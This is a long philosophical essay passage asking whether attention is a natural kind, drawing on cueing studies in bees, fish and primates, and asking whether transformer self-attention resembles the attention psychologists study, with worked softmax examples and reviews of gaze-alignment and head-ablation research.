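The strictest theory of natural kinds requires an essence, a property that every member of the kind has and nothing else has. For gold, that property is having atoms with 79 protons. Nobody has found such a property for attention. Amplifying signals isn't unique to attention, because brains do it for many purposes, and selection for action seems to leave out a sentry who is alert but has nothing to act on yet. Failing this standard isn't a serious objection to calling attention a natural kind, though, because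 dogs may fail it too.

Richard Boyd's theory is looser and has become the dominant one in the philosophy of biology and psychology. On Boyd's account, the members of a kind tend to share many scientifically useful properties, and some causal mechanism keeps those properties together. In influenza, for example, fever, cough, aching muscles and exhaustion often occur together because a virus causes them all, although some patients have no fever. A doctor who finds three of the symptoms can therefore expect the fourth.

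Visual spatial attention comes close to meeting Boyd's requirements. When a monkey attends to a place, it usually detects changes there better, its visual neurons respond more strongly, and those neurons share less random noise. The circuits that control gaze help to produce several of these effects. The effects don't always occur together. When Zénon and Krauzlis silenced the colliculus, the monkeys performed worse but the effects on their visual neurons remained. Boyd allows such exceptions. Attention as a whole meets his requirements much less well, because the party guest, the sentry and the Stroop volunteer share few known properties beyond doing better than they would if they weren't paying attention.

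*Natural kindness* (Slater, 2015) argues that a kind doesn't need a causal mechanism, only a stable cluster of properties in which some are a reliable sign of the others. On this view, attention could be a kind without a single mechanism, but only if its properties formed such a cluster. Alertness and selection don't seem to, since a sentry's being wide awake is a poor sign that the sentry has selected anything.

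Muhammad Ali Khalidi treats kinds as junctions in a network of causes, where a few core properties produce many others. In a hurricane, warm moist air rising around a centre of low pressure produces the wind, the rain and the storm surge. Selecting something to guide a response could be a core property, since it seems to produce quicker responses to the selected thing, better memory for it and a tendency to miss other things. But alertness would have a different core property, arousal, which speeds up responses to almost anything. On Khalidi's theory, selection and alertness look like two kinds with some effects in common.

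Members of other categories share only a function. Fish hearts have two main chambers and human hearts have four, but both pump blood. Monists are most likely to find unity in a shared function, since Wu's theory and Mole's both allow attention to involve different processes in different tasks. However, a shared function doesn't guarantee a natural kind. Some corkscrews use a lever and others force gas into the bottle, and someone who has studied one sort can predict little about how the other will break. So a functional theory of attention still has to establish how much else follows from the function.

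### Honeybees and spatial cues

Philosophers call a function multiply realised when different physical systems perform it, as springs and batteries both drive clocks. Attention may be multiply realised in human brains and in those of honeybees, which have no layered cortex. A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre and contains roughly a million neurons.

In *Rethinking human visual attention*, Eckstein, Mack and colleagues (2013) trained honeybees to find sugar water in a box with a front of one colour but not another. Each box stood on a second box, and a black cover on one of the lower boxes served as the cue. The cue was under the target colour 80% of the time. The researchers then took the sugar away and counted how often bees circled or landed on each box.

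The bees chose the target box more often when the cue was under it. They also did better when the colours were easier to tell apart, so they weren't simply following the cue. Four students and two macaques did a similar task on a screen, where they had to look at the brighter of two blurred discs after a cue that was right 75% of the time. Cues affected all three species, people most and bees least.

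Eckstein and colleagues compared the animals with an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes as many correct choices as the evidence allows. If the observer knows how strong the target is, it chooses the cued place whenever:

signal at cued place + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ d′ > signal at other place

Here p is the probability that the cue is right, and d′ is the observer's sensitivity. With a cue that is right 75% of the time and a d′ of 1, the model adds 1.1 to the signal at the cued place. It is then correct on 93% of valid trials and 47% of invalid ones, a difference of 46 percentage points. With a clearer target (d′ = 2), it adds only 0.55, and the difference shrinks to 12 points.

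The animals followed the same pattern, even though the strength of the target varied unpredictably for the people and monkeys. In people, the average difference was 53 points when the discs were identical and 18 when the target was clearest. In monkeys, it fell from 31 to about 12. The bees showed the pattern more weakly.

The evidence from the bees is also less secure. The effect on circling and landing was significant only when the researchers combined results from different colour pairs. Bees may also have left scents behind. When both boxes were the same colour and there was no cue, bees still entered the correct one 57.5% of the time, so the counts of circling and landing are more trustworthy than the counts of entries. A flying bee also changes its view as it approaches a box, so the experiment couldn't distinguish covert attention from moving the eyes.

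Using a cue to make a choice is also different from seeing better at the cued place. In primates, a sudden flash makes it easier to detect a faint target that appears nearby soon after. *Testing Bottom-up Cuing Effects on Target Detection and Discrimination in Bumblebees* (Robert, Callendret and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect by flashing a blue square for a fifth of a second before a dark disc appeared. The square did not help bumblebees find faint discs or distinguish discs of different contrast, and it did not change the direction in which they first flew. The researchers suspect that the cue was unsuitable, since flashing bars do capture the attention of fruit flies. For now, there is better evidence that bees use cues than that cues improve their vision.

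Birds provide a stronger case. *Costs and benefits of voluntary attention in crows* reports that two carrion crows, which also lack a layered neocortex, responded faster after valid cues than after neutral ones, and more slowly after invalid cues.

Wu sensibly says only that bees and primates might have different neural implementations of attention. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* proposes that these animals got both abilities from their last common ancestor. If so, attention in bees and people may be two versions of one ancient mechanism, much as a bat's wing and a human arm are versions of one limb.

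### Is attention like jade?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that multiple realisation is a problem for a scientific category. He used the example of jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist measures the density of a thousand pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, and gets about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre for each. The geologist can't conclude that all jade is this dense, because nephrite has a density of about 3.

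Kim thought the same would be true of pain if it had different physical bases in people and octopuses. A finding about human pain would then give us no reason to expect the same in an octopus. If attention is like jade, results from monkeys may not hold for bees, and results about listening to a voice may not hold for keeping watch.

Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Ned Block replied that things with different structures can still be alike in ways that matter to science. Octopus and human eyes, for example, evolved separately, but both have a lens and some way of focusing it, because an eye needs these to form sharp images. An octopus has no blind spot, however, because its nerve fibres leave from behind the retina instead of passing through it. A finding about one animal's eye therefore carries over to the other if it follows from the eye's function rather than its wiring.

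In the cueing experiments, attention seems more like eyes, which share features because they do the same job, than like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. An animal that chooses well should rely more on a cue when the target is faint, whatever its neurons are like, and people and monkeys clearly do. But for the same reason, a doctor relies more on a patient's history when a scan is blurred, so this finding may reflect good decision-making in general and nothing specific to attention.

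Inhibition of return, a slower response to a place where a flash recently appeared, is better evidence because the logic of the task doesn't require it. *Inhibition of return in the archer fish* (Gabay, Leibovich and colleagues, 2013) reports it in a fish that shoots down insects with jets of water. The effects resembled those in people. One explanation is that inhibition of return helps an animal avoid searching the same place twice. That would be a reason to expect it in other animals that search, even if their brains are very different.

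### Do findings about visual attention carry over?

Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if finding that it holds for some members of a category is a good reason to expect it of the rest. Kim objects that generalisations about jade are not projectible. We can test attention in the same way, by checking whether established findings about visual spatial attention hold for memory, hearing and alertness.

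One such finding, that valid cues improve performance and invalid cues impair it, also holds for memory. In 2003 Ivan Griffin and Anna Christina Nobre cued a location either before a display appeared or after it had disappeared, and found both effects in each case.

The results for hearing are mixed. Charles Spence and Jon Driver reported in 1994 that when a cue predicted where a sound would come from, listeners were better at judging both its location and its pitch. A sound cue that didn't predict the location helped only with judging location. In 2006, Katherine Roberts and two colleagues gave 40 volunteers a visual and an auditory version of the Attention Network Test. Spatial cues sped up responses in the visual version but not in the auditory one. Conflicting information impaired performance by a similar amount in both versions, and people who were more affected in one tended to be more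 affected in the other. In that study, results about executive attention carried over from sight to hearing better than results about orienting did.

Inhibition of return also occurs beyond sight. Todd Mondor and colleagues found in 1998 that listeners can be slower to respond to a sound that repeats the location or pitch of an earlier one. In 2013 Matthew Johnson and colleagues found that when people thought back to one of two things they had just seen, they were then slower to respond to that thing than to the other.

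The generalisations fail for alertness. A warning tone doesn't pick out a place, so it can't favour the wrong one, and there is no marked place to return to. Where spatial cues and warnings can be compared directly, they have opposite effects. In Fan and colleagues' results, a cue to the location of the arrows made conflicting arrows easier to deal with, while a warning alone made them harder. A researcher who had studied only spatial cues would have been wrong to expect alertness to help with conflict too.

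These findings are few, and similar results can have different causes. For example, a cue to a remembered object may help partly by keeping the memory from fading, which isn't a risk for an object that stays on the screen. Still, the findings suggest that selecting sights, selecting sounds and selecting memories have more in common with each other than with alertness. If there is a broad natural kind, it is probably selective attention, which doesn't include the state of the sentry who is alert to nothing in particular.

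### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Philosophers who classify by mechanism usually recommend splitting a category whose members depend on different mechanisms and merging categories that depend on the same one. This advice seems to imply that attention is at least two things. But Carl Craver pointed out in 2009 that to follow it, we need to know how to count mechanisms, and that where one ends and another begins depends partly on what we want to explain.

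A doctor's explanation of a patient's high blood pressure may include the kidneys, which control how much salt and water the body keeps. The doctor can usually leave the kidneys out when explaining the sound of the patient's heartbeat, so no single boundary around the mechanism of circulation is right for both explanations.

With attention, too, the relevant mechanism depends on what is being explained. The colliculus belongs in an explanation of why a monkey fails to report a change at a cued place. But it doesn't belong in an explanation of how attention boosts neural responses in two motion areas, because silencing it in Zénon and Krauzlis's experiment left that boost intact. Similarly, the circuits that make a monkey attend to a bright object partly differ from those that make it attend to a place it has learned to watch, but the chosen object may win out in visual cortex through the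 same competition in both cases.

These boundaries aren't arbitrary, because once researchers have chosen a result to explain, whether silencing part of the brain changes it is a matter of fact. But the claim that attention really splits in two is incomplete until someone says what the split should help explain. The difference between sensitivity and criterion is essential to a researcher who wants to predict how neurons in V4 will respond, but an employer who wants to know whether security guards miss fewer intruders after a break can ignore it.

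The level of detail matters as well as the boundary. As Taylor argues in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* (2018), Boyd's account doesn't specify how many properties the members of a kind must share, or how finely to describe those properties and the mechanism behind them. Taylor thinks the account may be a good description of what kinds are in general, but a bad "cookie cutter" for separating kinds from everything else.

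Taylor suggests looking instead at whether the shared properties lead to successful predictions. In the case of emotions, the general idea that they are appraisals of a situation gave researchers a reason to look for emotional behaviour in lambs, but the predictions they tested were narrower. A lamb that notices something sudden should startle and its heart should beat faster, while a lamb that notices something new should turn to look and its heart rate should vary. These predictions succeeded, but they depend on what distinguishes the appraisals, not on what all emotions share. Taylor concludes that there is no determinate answer to whether emotions are a natural kind.

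Research on attention has a similar pattern. The general idea that animals have to select some information over the rest motivates experiments on bees and fish, but those experiments test predictions about cueing or inhibition of return. By Taylor's standard, attention as a whole may be a borderline case of a natural kind.

### Do the subdivisions do better?

Visual spatial attention supports many more predictions than attention in general, so the natural kinds may be specific forms of attention. Xia and colleagues expect each widely studied form to have some neural circuitry of its own. But these forms can usually be divided further. Shalev and van Ede (2021), in *About time*, note that even "temporal attention" covers several distinguishable phenomena. These include the time spatial attention takes to have its effect and the use of a rhythm to anticipate when something will happen.

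Researchers could keep splitting categories of attention until each had exactly one mechanism, but a category that covers one task in one species leaves little to generalise about. Boyd's account requires a kind to be uniform enough for predictions to succeed and broad enough for them to be worth making.

Other results fall between the subdivisions. At the 2024 Vision Sciences Society symposium, Shomstein called them "attentional platypuses", because a platypus seems to fit with neither mammals nor birds. *Intrusive Effects of Task-Irrelevant Information on Visual Selective Attention*, a review by Shomstein, Malcolm and Nah, contains likely examples. In one experiment, people saw a make-up brush in the middle of the screen, with a lipstick on one side and a pepper grinder on the other, and then had to identify a letter that appeared on one of the objects. They were faster and more accurate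 when it appeared on the lipstick, although the connection between lipstick and brush never predicted the letter's location.

In other experiments, the objects were the same size on the screen but differed in real size, like a domino and a bulldozer. People identified letters faster on objects they knew to be small. The larger they rated an object's real size, the slower they were.

Neither effect fits the usual categories. The lipstick wasn't more conspicuous than the pepper grinder, and it had nothing to do with the person's goal. The effect could count as selection history, because people have often seen lipsticks with make-up brushes, but that category would then include almost anything a person has learned.

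Shomstein's alternative is dynamically weighted prioritisation, in which many factors affect an object's priority and each factor's weight can change with the situation. In an invented example, the lipstick and the pepper grinder might score equally for conspicuousness and for relevance to the goal, while the lipstick scores 1 for its connection to the brush and the grinder scores 0. If that connection has a weight of 0.2, the lipstick has an advantage of 0.2. If the weight falls to 0.05 a second later, so does the advantage. Researchers would ask how much each factor contributed instead of which category of attention was at work.

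This makes it easier to think of selective attention as one kind that varies by degree. *Attention as a multi‐level system of weights and balances* extends the idea to competition between outside events and a person's own thoughts, which could cover a sentry who is tempted to daydream. It also allows the weighing mechanisms to differ between levels, so the unity is again one of function. The main risk is that a model with enough adjustable weights can fit any result. Such a model will support predictions only if researchers can estimate the weights in one experiment and use them in the next.

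Shomstein offers the model as a supplement to the existing categories, and the platypus comparison supports this. Biologists eventually classified the platypus as an egg-laying mammal. They had to change their idea of what mammals are like, but they kept the category.

### From "not a natural kind" to "drop the word"

Suppose that attention as a whole turns out not to be a natural kind. Griffiths and Machery's arguments about emotions and concepts suggest a reason to stop using the term:

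1. Psychologists should keep a category in their theories only if it supports many useful generalisations.
2. Only natural kinds support many useful generalisations.
3. Attention is not a natural kind.
4. So psychologists should drop "attention" from their theories.

Griffiths wrote in 1997 that "emotion" should be "eliminated from our psychological vocabulary", because sudden fright and lasting guilt are too different for one theory to cover. Machery argued that "concept" covers three kinds of knowledge, each a natural kind. Someone's knowledge of dogs might include a list of typical features (a prototype), memories of particular dogs (exemplars) and an understanding of why dogs behave as they do (a theory).

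Their opponents accept many of the same facts. Daniel Weiskopf points out that people store all concepts in long-term memory and can combine them, such as "wooden" and "spoon". Machery agrees, but replies that the rules for storing and combining the three sorts probably differ. Louis Charland argues that all emotions are felt evaluations of a situation, and Griffiths answers that this category is too broad. Taylor thinks these debates have reached an impasse because each side describes the same things at a different level of detail.

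Premise 3 faces the same impasse. A monist can say that every case of selective attention gives priority to something, and an eliminativist can reply that the brain does this in different ways for a sound and a memory. If nothing settles which level of detail is right, the claim that attention is not a natural kind is too uncertain to justify changing the vocabulary of a whole science.

The claim that only natural kinds support useful generalisations is doubtful too. In 1912 the biochemist Casimir Funk coined the word "vitamine" for substances that prevent diseases such as beriberi, because he believed they were all amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. Many weren't, so chemists dropped the final "e" but kept the word. Vitamins have no common chemical structure and do different things in the body, but people need all of them in small amounts and fall ill without them. These generalisations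 follow, or nearly follow, from the definition of a vitamin, so on most theories vitamins would be a poor natural kind. The generalisations are still useful, because they give a doctor with a puzzling patient a reason to ask about diet.

An eliminativist could give up the claim that only natural kinds are useful and argue instead that the word "attention" misleads researchers. Machery partly argues this way about "concept", which he thinks leads psychologists to dispute which theory of concepts is correct when the theories describe different things. "Attention" can mislead people in the same way, and may have done so when clinical psychologists treated several unrelated measures of attentional bias as interchangeable. But this argument depends on evidence about researchers rather than on a theory of kinds. An eliminativist would have to show that the word often causes such mistakes and that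 people who said "selection" or "priority" would make fewer.

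## Is the "attention" in a transformer the attention that psychologists study?

Engineers also use the word "attention", to mean a calculation inside the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current chatbots. The calculation has an exact definition, so we can compare it step by step with what psychologists study.

### How the word entered machine translation

In 2014 a typical neural translation program used an encoder to compress the source sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder to write the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had six words or fifty, and translations got worse as sentences got longer.

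Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had the encoder keep a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before writing each new word, the decoder scored how relevant every source word was, turned the scores into weights that added up to 1, and used these to average the lists. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the most weight on "Area" for "zone", then worked backwards through the English phrase. For programs trained on sentences of up to 50 words, scores on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 17.8 to 26.8.

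Bahdanau and colleagues wrote of their translation program, "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder." They also called the mechanism a soft search and a soft alignment, and either name would have described it just as well. They were offering an intuition about the program, not a theory of human attention. Psychologists often describe attention as a way of coping with a bottleneck, but Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the mechanism to remove one.

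Three years later, in *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the parts of the network that processed words one after another and built the transformer around attention. Most of its attention layers use self-attention, in which each position in a text draws information from other positions in the same text.

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. A self-attention layer then updates each token in five steps:

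1. It uses three learned sets of multipliers to turn every token's list into three new lists, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the key of each available token, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The total is a raw score.
3. It divides each raw score by the square root of the key's length.
4. It turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a formula called the softmax.
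5. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds up the results.

The softmax is:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all available tokens

Suppose the layer is updating "barked" in "The dog barked". Each key in the original transformer had 64 numbers, so the layer divides the raw scores by 8, the square root of 64. The raw scores here are invented.

| Token | Raw score | Scaled score | e^(score) | Weight |
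|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| barked | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Each value is actually a long list of numbers, but if the values were single numbers, 10 for "dog", 20 for "barked" and 30 for "The", the output would be 6.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 14.2. Without the division by 8, "dog" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights make a network hard to train.

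Each layer performs this calculation several times at once, with different multipliers each time, and engineers call each copy a head. One head might link "barked" to "dog" while another links it to the word just before it. A single head would have to average the two. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer. It stacked six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, so later layers could use what earlier ones had combined. By the second layer, the numbers for "dog" may already reflect the "The" in front of it.

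### Capacity and competition

People can take in only so much at once. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, point out that a transformer can process its whole input in parallel if it has enough computing power. They therefore see its attention as a way to find relationships in the input rather than to cope with limited capacity. Self-attention even adds to the processing load, because it scores each token against every other token. A text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons.

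Tsotsos (2022), in *When We Study the Ability to Attend*, argues that the brain copes easily with the amount of input from the eye, and that people need attention because there are too many ways to group that input. For example, someone looking among 1,000 stars for six that form a regular hexagon has about 1.4 million billion sets of six to choose from. A self-attention head compares tokens only in pairs, which makes a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens. It therefore avoids the problem that Tsotsos thinks attention exists to solve, although later layers can combine the pairs into larger groups.

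The two kinds of attention are more alike in how items compete. If the scaled score of "barked" rises from 1 to 2, the weight on "dog" falls from 0.67 to 0.47, even though the score of "dog" has not changed. The transformer's weighted average also resembles the one that describes how two objects compete to drive a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex.

A softmax gives some weight to everything it scores, so even "The" gets 9%. Human attention may be similar, since Treisman proposed in 1964 that people turn unattended messages down without blocking them. Engineers have also built versions that do exclude things. *Understanding Attention* (Sawant and Singh, 2020) describes "hard" attention, which selects one patch of an image at a time.

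The number of competitions is a bigger difference. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, has 5,120 heads, and a token that gets little weight in one can get a lot in another. In a monkey's brain, an object that wins in one area tends to win in connected areas too, so we can reasonably say that the monkey is attending to that object. The self-attention formula doesn't require the heads to favor the same tokens. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) treats this variation between heads as an advantage. The heads of an image-processing transformer could highlight several separate regions at once, whereas a model trained on human gaze produced smoother maps with a single peak.

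### Responses, conflict and readiness

On Wu's theory, attending to something means selecting it to guide a response. A large attention weight doesn't guarantee that a token guides the model's response, because later layers may make little use of what the head passes on. To find out, experimenters have to change or remove the head and see whether the answer changes.

Like the Stroop volunteer, who has to choose between two answers, a language model has to choose between possible answers. It does so after its last layer, where another softmax turns a score for every word in its vocabulary into a probability. If "red" and "green" are both plausible, the model settles on one of them at this step. Engineers don't call this step attention, even though the softmax formula is the same as in self-attention.

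Self-attention has no counterpart to alertness, the readiness a sentry maintains before anything happens. A layer calculates nothing until it has tokens to work on. For each token, a head's attention weights add up to 1 whether the text is an urgent warning or a shopping list, so the head can shift weight from one token to another but can't increase the total.

Zhao and colleagues also say that attention in transformers is entirely driven by data, whereas people can direct theirs towards a goal. This overstates the difference for language models that follow instructions. The instruction is part of the text, so "name the ink colour" can change the queries and keys of later tokens, and so the attention weights. The weights therefore don't depend only on the material the model is asked about, though whether this amounts to having a goal is a separate question.

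The human task closest to self-attention may be one that uses memory. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) notes that the text available to a transformer represents past states, so self-attention works across time and involves something like working memory. In that respect, it is more like picking out one object from a display that has vanished than watching a place on a screen.

### Do the weights match human gaze?

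If self-attention works like human attention, its largest weights might fall where people look. Early tests gave mixed results. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared three families of language models with the eye movements of 12 readers. The average weights in the last layer matched reading times weakly or not at all. A measure that traced the weights back through all the layers matched them much better, about as well as a classic model of reading. But on film reviews, ranking words by how rare they are gave an even closer match. People look longer at rare words, so a measure can predict gaze without having much to do with attention.

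Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to caption images and recorded the gaze of 49 people who described the same 200 images aloud. Two of the networks had transformer decoders, while the other two had an older type of decoder with the kind of attention Bahdanau and colleagues introduced. The researchers scored each network's match with human gaze as a percentage of the match between one person and another.

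| | Match with human gaze | Image patches effectively covered, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18 to 26 |
| Older decoders | 81–89% | About 195 |
| Transformer decoders | 47–74% | 91 to 148 |

The older decoders matched gaze best even though they spread their weight almost evenly over the whole image. This is possible because the measure compares only the rank order of the patches, not the size of the differences in weight. A simple formula from 2006, which marks the parts of an image that stand out and has no learned attention, did about as well as the best of the four networks when people described the whole scene.

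The transformer decoders changed their attention weights more than people changed their gaze between two tasks, describing a scene and saying what someone in it was paying attention to. But the researchers had given each network extra training before the second task, so the change could come from that training rather than from the network adapting its attention when given a new goal.

None of these comparisons tests whether the weights matter to the answer. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing heads from 17 language models. People and models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The people saw icons, and the models got words or symbols. In all 17 models, some heads put extra weight on the odd one out, such as the B, and their weights correlated with people's gaze (0.37 on average).

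Removing those heads lowered average accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads did, and it usually did less harm. But removing the heads identified as most important to the answer lowered accuracy by up to 43 points more than random removal. Heads that favoured repeated symbols ran counter to human gaze, yet removing them lowered accuracy by up to 11 points more than random removal.

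Some of the gaze-like heads might still contribute, since other heads could do the same job and make up for their loss. The odd one out was also the correct answer in five of the eight patterns, so people may have looked at it because it stood out or because it was the answer. But the most important heads put extra weight on the same symbol in those five patterns. So we can't tell from a head's weights alone whether it is doing anything useful. Pinier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the softmax makes every head put its weight somewhere, even when its output has little effect.

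### Is it grouping instead?

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. According to *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023), the scores measure how similar the patches are, and the weighted sum makes similar patches more alike. This resembles perceptual grouping in people, who see alternating rows of red and blue shapes as two groups. The paper adds that images pass through these networks in one direction, without feedback from goals, so at best the networks could model the attention that conspicuous objects attract.

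The researchers tested that possibility with images in which one item differed from the rest in colour, size or orientation. People notice such an item almost at once, but the attention layers generally gave more prominence to the other items or to the background. This is good evidence that the layers don't reproduce the way conspicuous things capture human attention.

The evidence for grouping is weaker. The researchers showed the networks two sets of shapes and found that the attention layers' output differed between the sets. But a layer that merely responded more to red than to blue would pass this test without grouping anything. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that two items are similar. The query and the key come from different multipliers, so "barked" can match "dog" without resembling it. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision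 Transformers*, found that early layers in many vision transformers attend more to similar patches, but note that dissimilar patches can supply useful context.

Grouping and attention are also connected in people. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), 72 students judged whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. They answered faster when the dots were on the same object, which suggests that the first dot helped them select the whole object. A layer that groups patches could therefore contribute to something like attention to objects, even if grouping is all the layer does.

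### Attention layers without competition, and selection without attention layers

Adeli and colleagues also tested how well networks could do the two-dot task. They trained a small add-on to answer using what each network had computed about the two dot locations. Some of the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image and have no self-attention.

| Network | Self-attention? | How it was trained | Correct answers |
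|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Yes | On images without labels | 91.9% |
| Two other transformers | Yes | To classify labelled images | 70.6% and 72.2% |
| Convolutional network | No | To imitate a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| Two other convolutional networks | No | To classify labelled images | 60.0% and 67.4% |

Training made more difference than self-attention did. The convolutional network trained to imitate a transformer did much better than the transformers trained to classify images. A network can therefore do this kind of grouping without self-attention, though self-attention may make the grouping easier to learn, since the convolutional network learned from a transformer.

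Language models show the same gap between the label and the function. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) lists several formulas that engineers call attention. One replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 based only on that token's score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. If the second score rises, the first weight stays at 0.88, so the tokens don't compete for weight as they do under softmax.

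Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, has no attention layers. It keeps a running summary of the text, and each new token affects how much of that summary the network overwrites. Such a network can retain a name and let filler words fade, which sounds more like selection than sigmoid attention does. Some language models combine such layers with ordinary self-attention to save computation on long texts.

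In machine learning, "attention" names a family of formulas that use matching scores to weight information. An engineer who says a model has no attention layers is describing how it combines information, and the model may still be good at ignoring irrelevant details.

### What a shared name can show

Calling a transformer's layers "attention layers" doesn't show that transformers attend. The name comes from an intuition about a translation program, and at most it gives researchers a reason to check whether findings about human attention also hold for the layers. Competition carries over fairly well but readiness doesn't, and a match with human gaze is a poor guide to which heads matter.

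The difference between the transformer's formula and what happens in the brain is an equally bad reason to conclude that transformers can't attend. Researchers attribute attention even to honeybees, which have no cortex. The formula also describes only one kind of layer. We don't expect to find a person's attention in a single type of synapse, and a language model could favour relevant information through the combined effect of many layers of different kinds. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test how the whole system handles distractions.

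## Does the question "Do machines attend?" have one answer?

If a language model passed every test of how it handles distractions, whether this showed that it attends would depend on what attention is. Each position on attention therefore has its own implications for machines.

For a monist, "Does this machine attend?" has a correct answer, and finding it requires the right theory of attention. Monists could therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it attends. For example, a model might pick one sentence out of a long contract and answer a question from it. If attention is amplification, and the theory applies to artificial neurons as well as real ones, the model attends when it boosts some of its competing signals. Wu and Jennings would also need to know whether the model is a subject that does the selecting. On Watzl's theory, evidence that the model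 was conscious would be evidence that it attends.

For a conceptual pluralist, the question is incomplete until someone specifies a concept of attention. A model might attend in Kentridge's sense, because it uses one piece of information among many to do a task, but not in Posner's sense of alerting. Someone who knew both results would have nothing left to discover about whether the model "really" attends.

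Conceptual eliminativists would replace the question. Britt Anderson might ask how a hint that the answer is in the third document changes a model's behavior, and whether the change is as large as the hint's reliability justifies. Hommel might ask which mechanisms settle the competition between possible responses.

On a family-resemblance view, some machines may be borderline cases. A language model resembles the party guest when it follows one thread among several, and the Stroop volunteer when it chooses between two answers. It is less like the sentry. Natural-kind pluralists can give any of these answers, but they would warn that a machine's success on one test of attention is a poor reason to expect it to succeed on another.

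### Ambiguity, vagueness and false presupposition

A question can lack a simple answer for several reasons. "Is there a bat in the shed?" is ambiguous, because "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Is Tom tall?" is vague if Tom is slightly above average height, because "tall" has no sharp boundary. "Has Tom stopped smoking?" has a false presupposition if Tom never smoked, so both "yes" and "no" are misleading.

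Only a false presupposition makes a question ill-posed in the strict sense. We can answer the question about the bat once we know which meaning the speaker intends, and we can state Tom's height exactly even if we can't say whether he is tall.

"Do machines attend?" is ambiguous if conceptual pluralists are right, and vague if "attention" is a family-resemblance term. It could be both, since each meaning of "attention" might itself be vague. For example, there is no exact point at which a cue helps enough to count as directing attention.

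The question "Do machines attend?" does not obviously presuppose anything false. If attention did not exist, "no" would be a true answer, as it is to "Is this house haunted?" if there are no ghosts. But some related questions do assume too much. "Which part of the model is its attention?" assumes that some part is, and "Do machines have the one ability we call attention?" assumes that there is only one. Eliminativists and pluralists can reject those questions and still accept that "Do machines attend?" makes sense.

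The word "machines" causes a separate problem. "Do animals fly?" has no single answer either, because sparrows fly and pigs don't.

### Five narrower questions

The table replaces the general question with five narrower ones. A machine could meet some of the criteria and not others.

| Concept | Criterion | A test for a machine | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-driven selection | A cue gives one item an advantage over others | Hint at which document holds the answer, and make some hints wrong | Some networks designed or trained for cueing tasks can do them. Visual search gives indirect evidence about general-purpose models |
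| Conflict resolution | The system gives the response its task requires despite a strong competing one | Stroop and flanker tasks | Conflict lowers accuracy in most models tested, often much more than in people |
| Sustained readiness | The system stays sensitive to something that has not happened yet | Give a warning before some targets and vary the wait | Some models drift from their instructions during long tasks, which is only indirect evidence |
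| Availability to working memory | Information becomes available for report, reasoning and deliberate action | Ask whether the current letter matches an earlier one | Many models wrongly report matches, even with the earlier letters in view |
| Selection for action | A subject selects something to guide a response | Alter the selected item, then the others, and see which changes affect the response | Models can select information to guide answers, but it is disputed whether they are subjects |

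### Cueing and visual search

*A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) describes a network trained to detect a change in the orientation of a pattern. A cue marked one position and showed how likely any change was to happen there, from 25% to 100%. *An Active Inference Model of Covert and Overt Visual Attention* (2025) simulated Posner's cueing task with a different kind of system. In both studies, researchers designed or trained the system for cueing, so we can infer little about general-purpose models from its performance.

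A text version could test such models. A researcher could hide one fact in 20 documents and say which document probably contains it, with the hint right 80% of the time. If the model did better than usual after correct hints and worse after wrong ones, the hints would be directing its search. Only one document should contain a plausible answer, because otherwise the model could use the hint just to decide which of two answers to trust.

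Visual search tests a related ability, because people use what they know about a target to guide their search. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed the same images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models. Each had to say whether a plain yellow square (a cube in the 3D images) was present among 4 to 256 objects. People and models both found the target easily when it was the only yellow object. Both did worse when they had to combine colour and shape, such as when finding a yellow square among blue squares and yellow circles. Across 18 types of search, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82.

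The models' results no longer resembled people's when the target was absent. People usually took longer on these trials and made fewer mistakes. In the search among blue squares and yellow circles, the models missed at most 9% of targets, but with 256 objects they wrongly reported a target on more than half of the trials without one. In a harder 3D search, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there.

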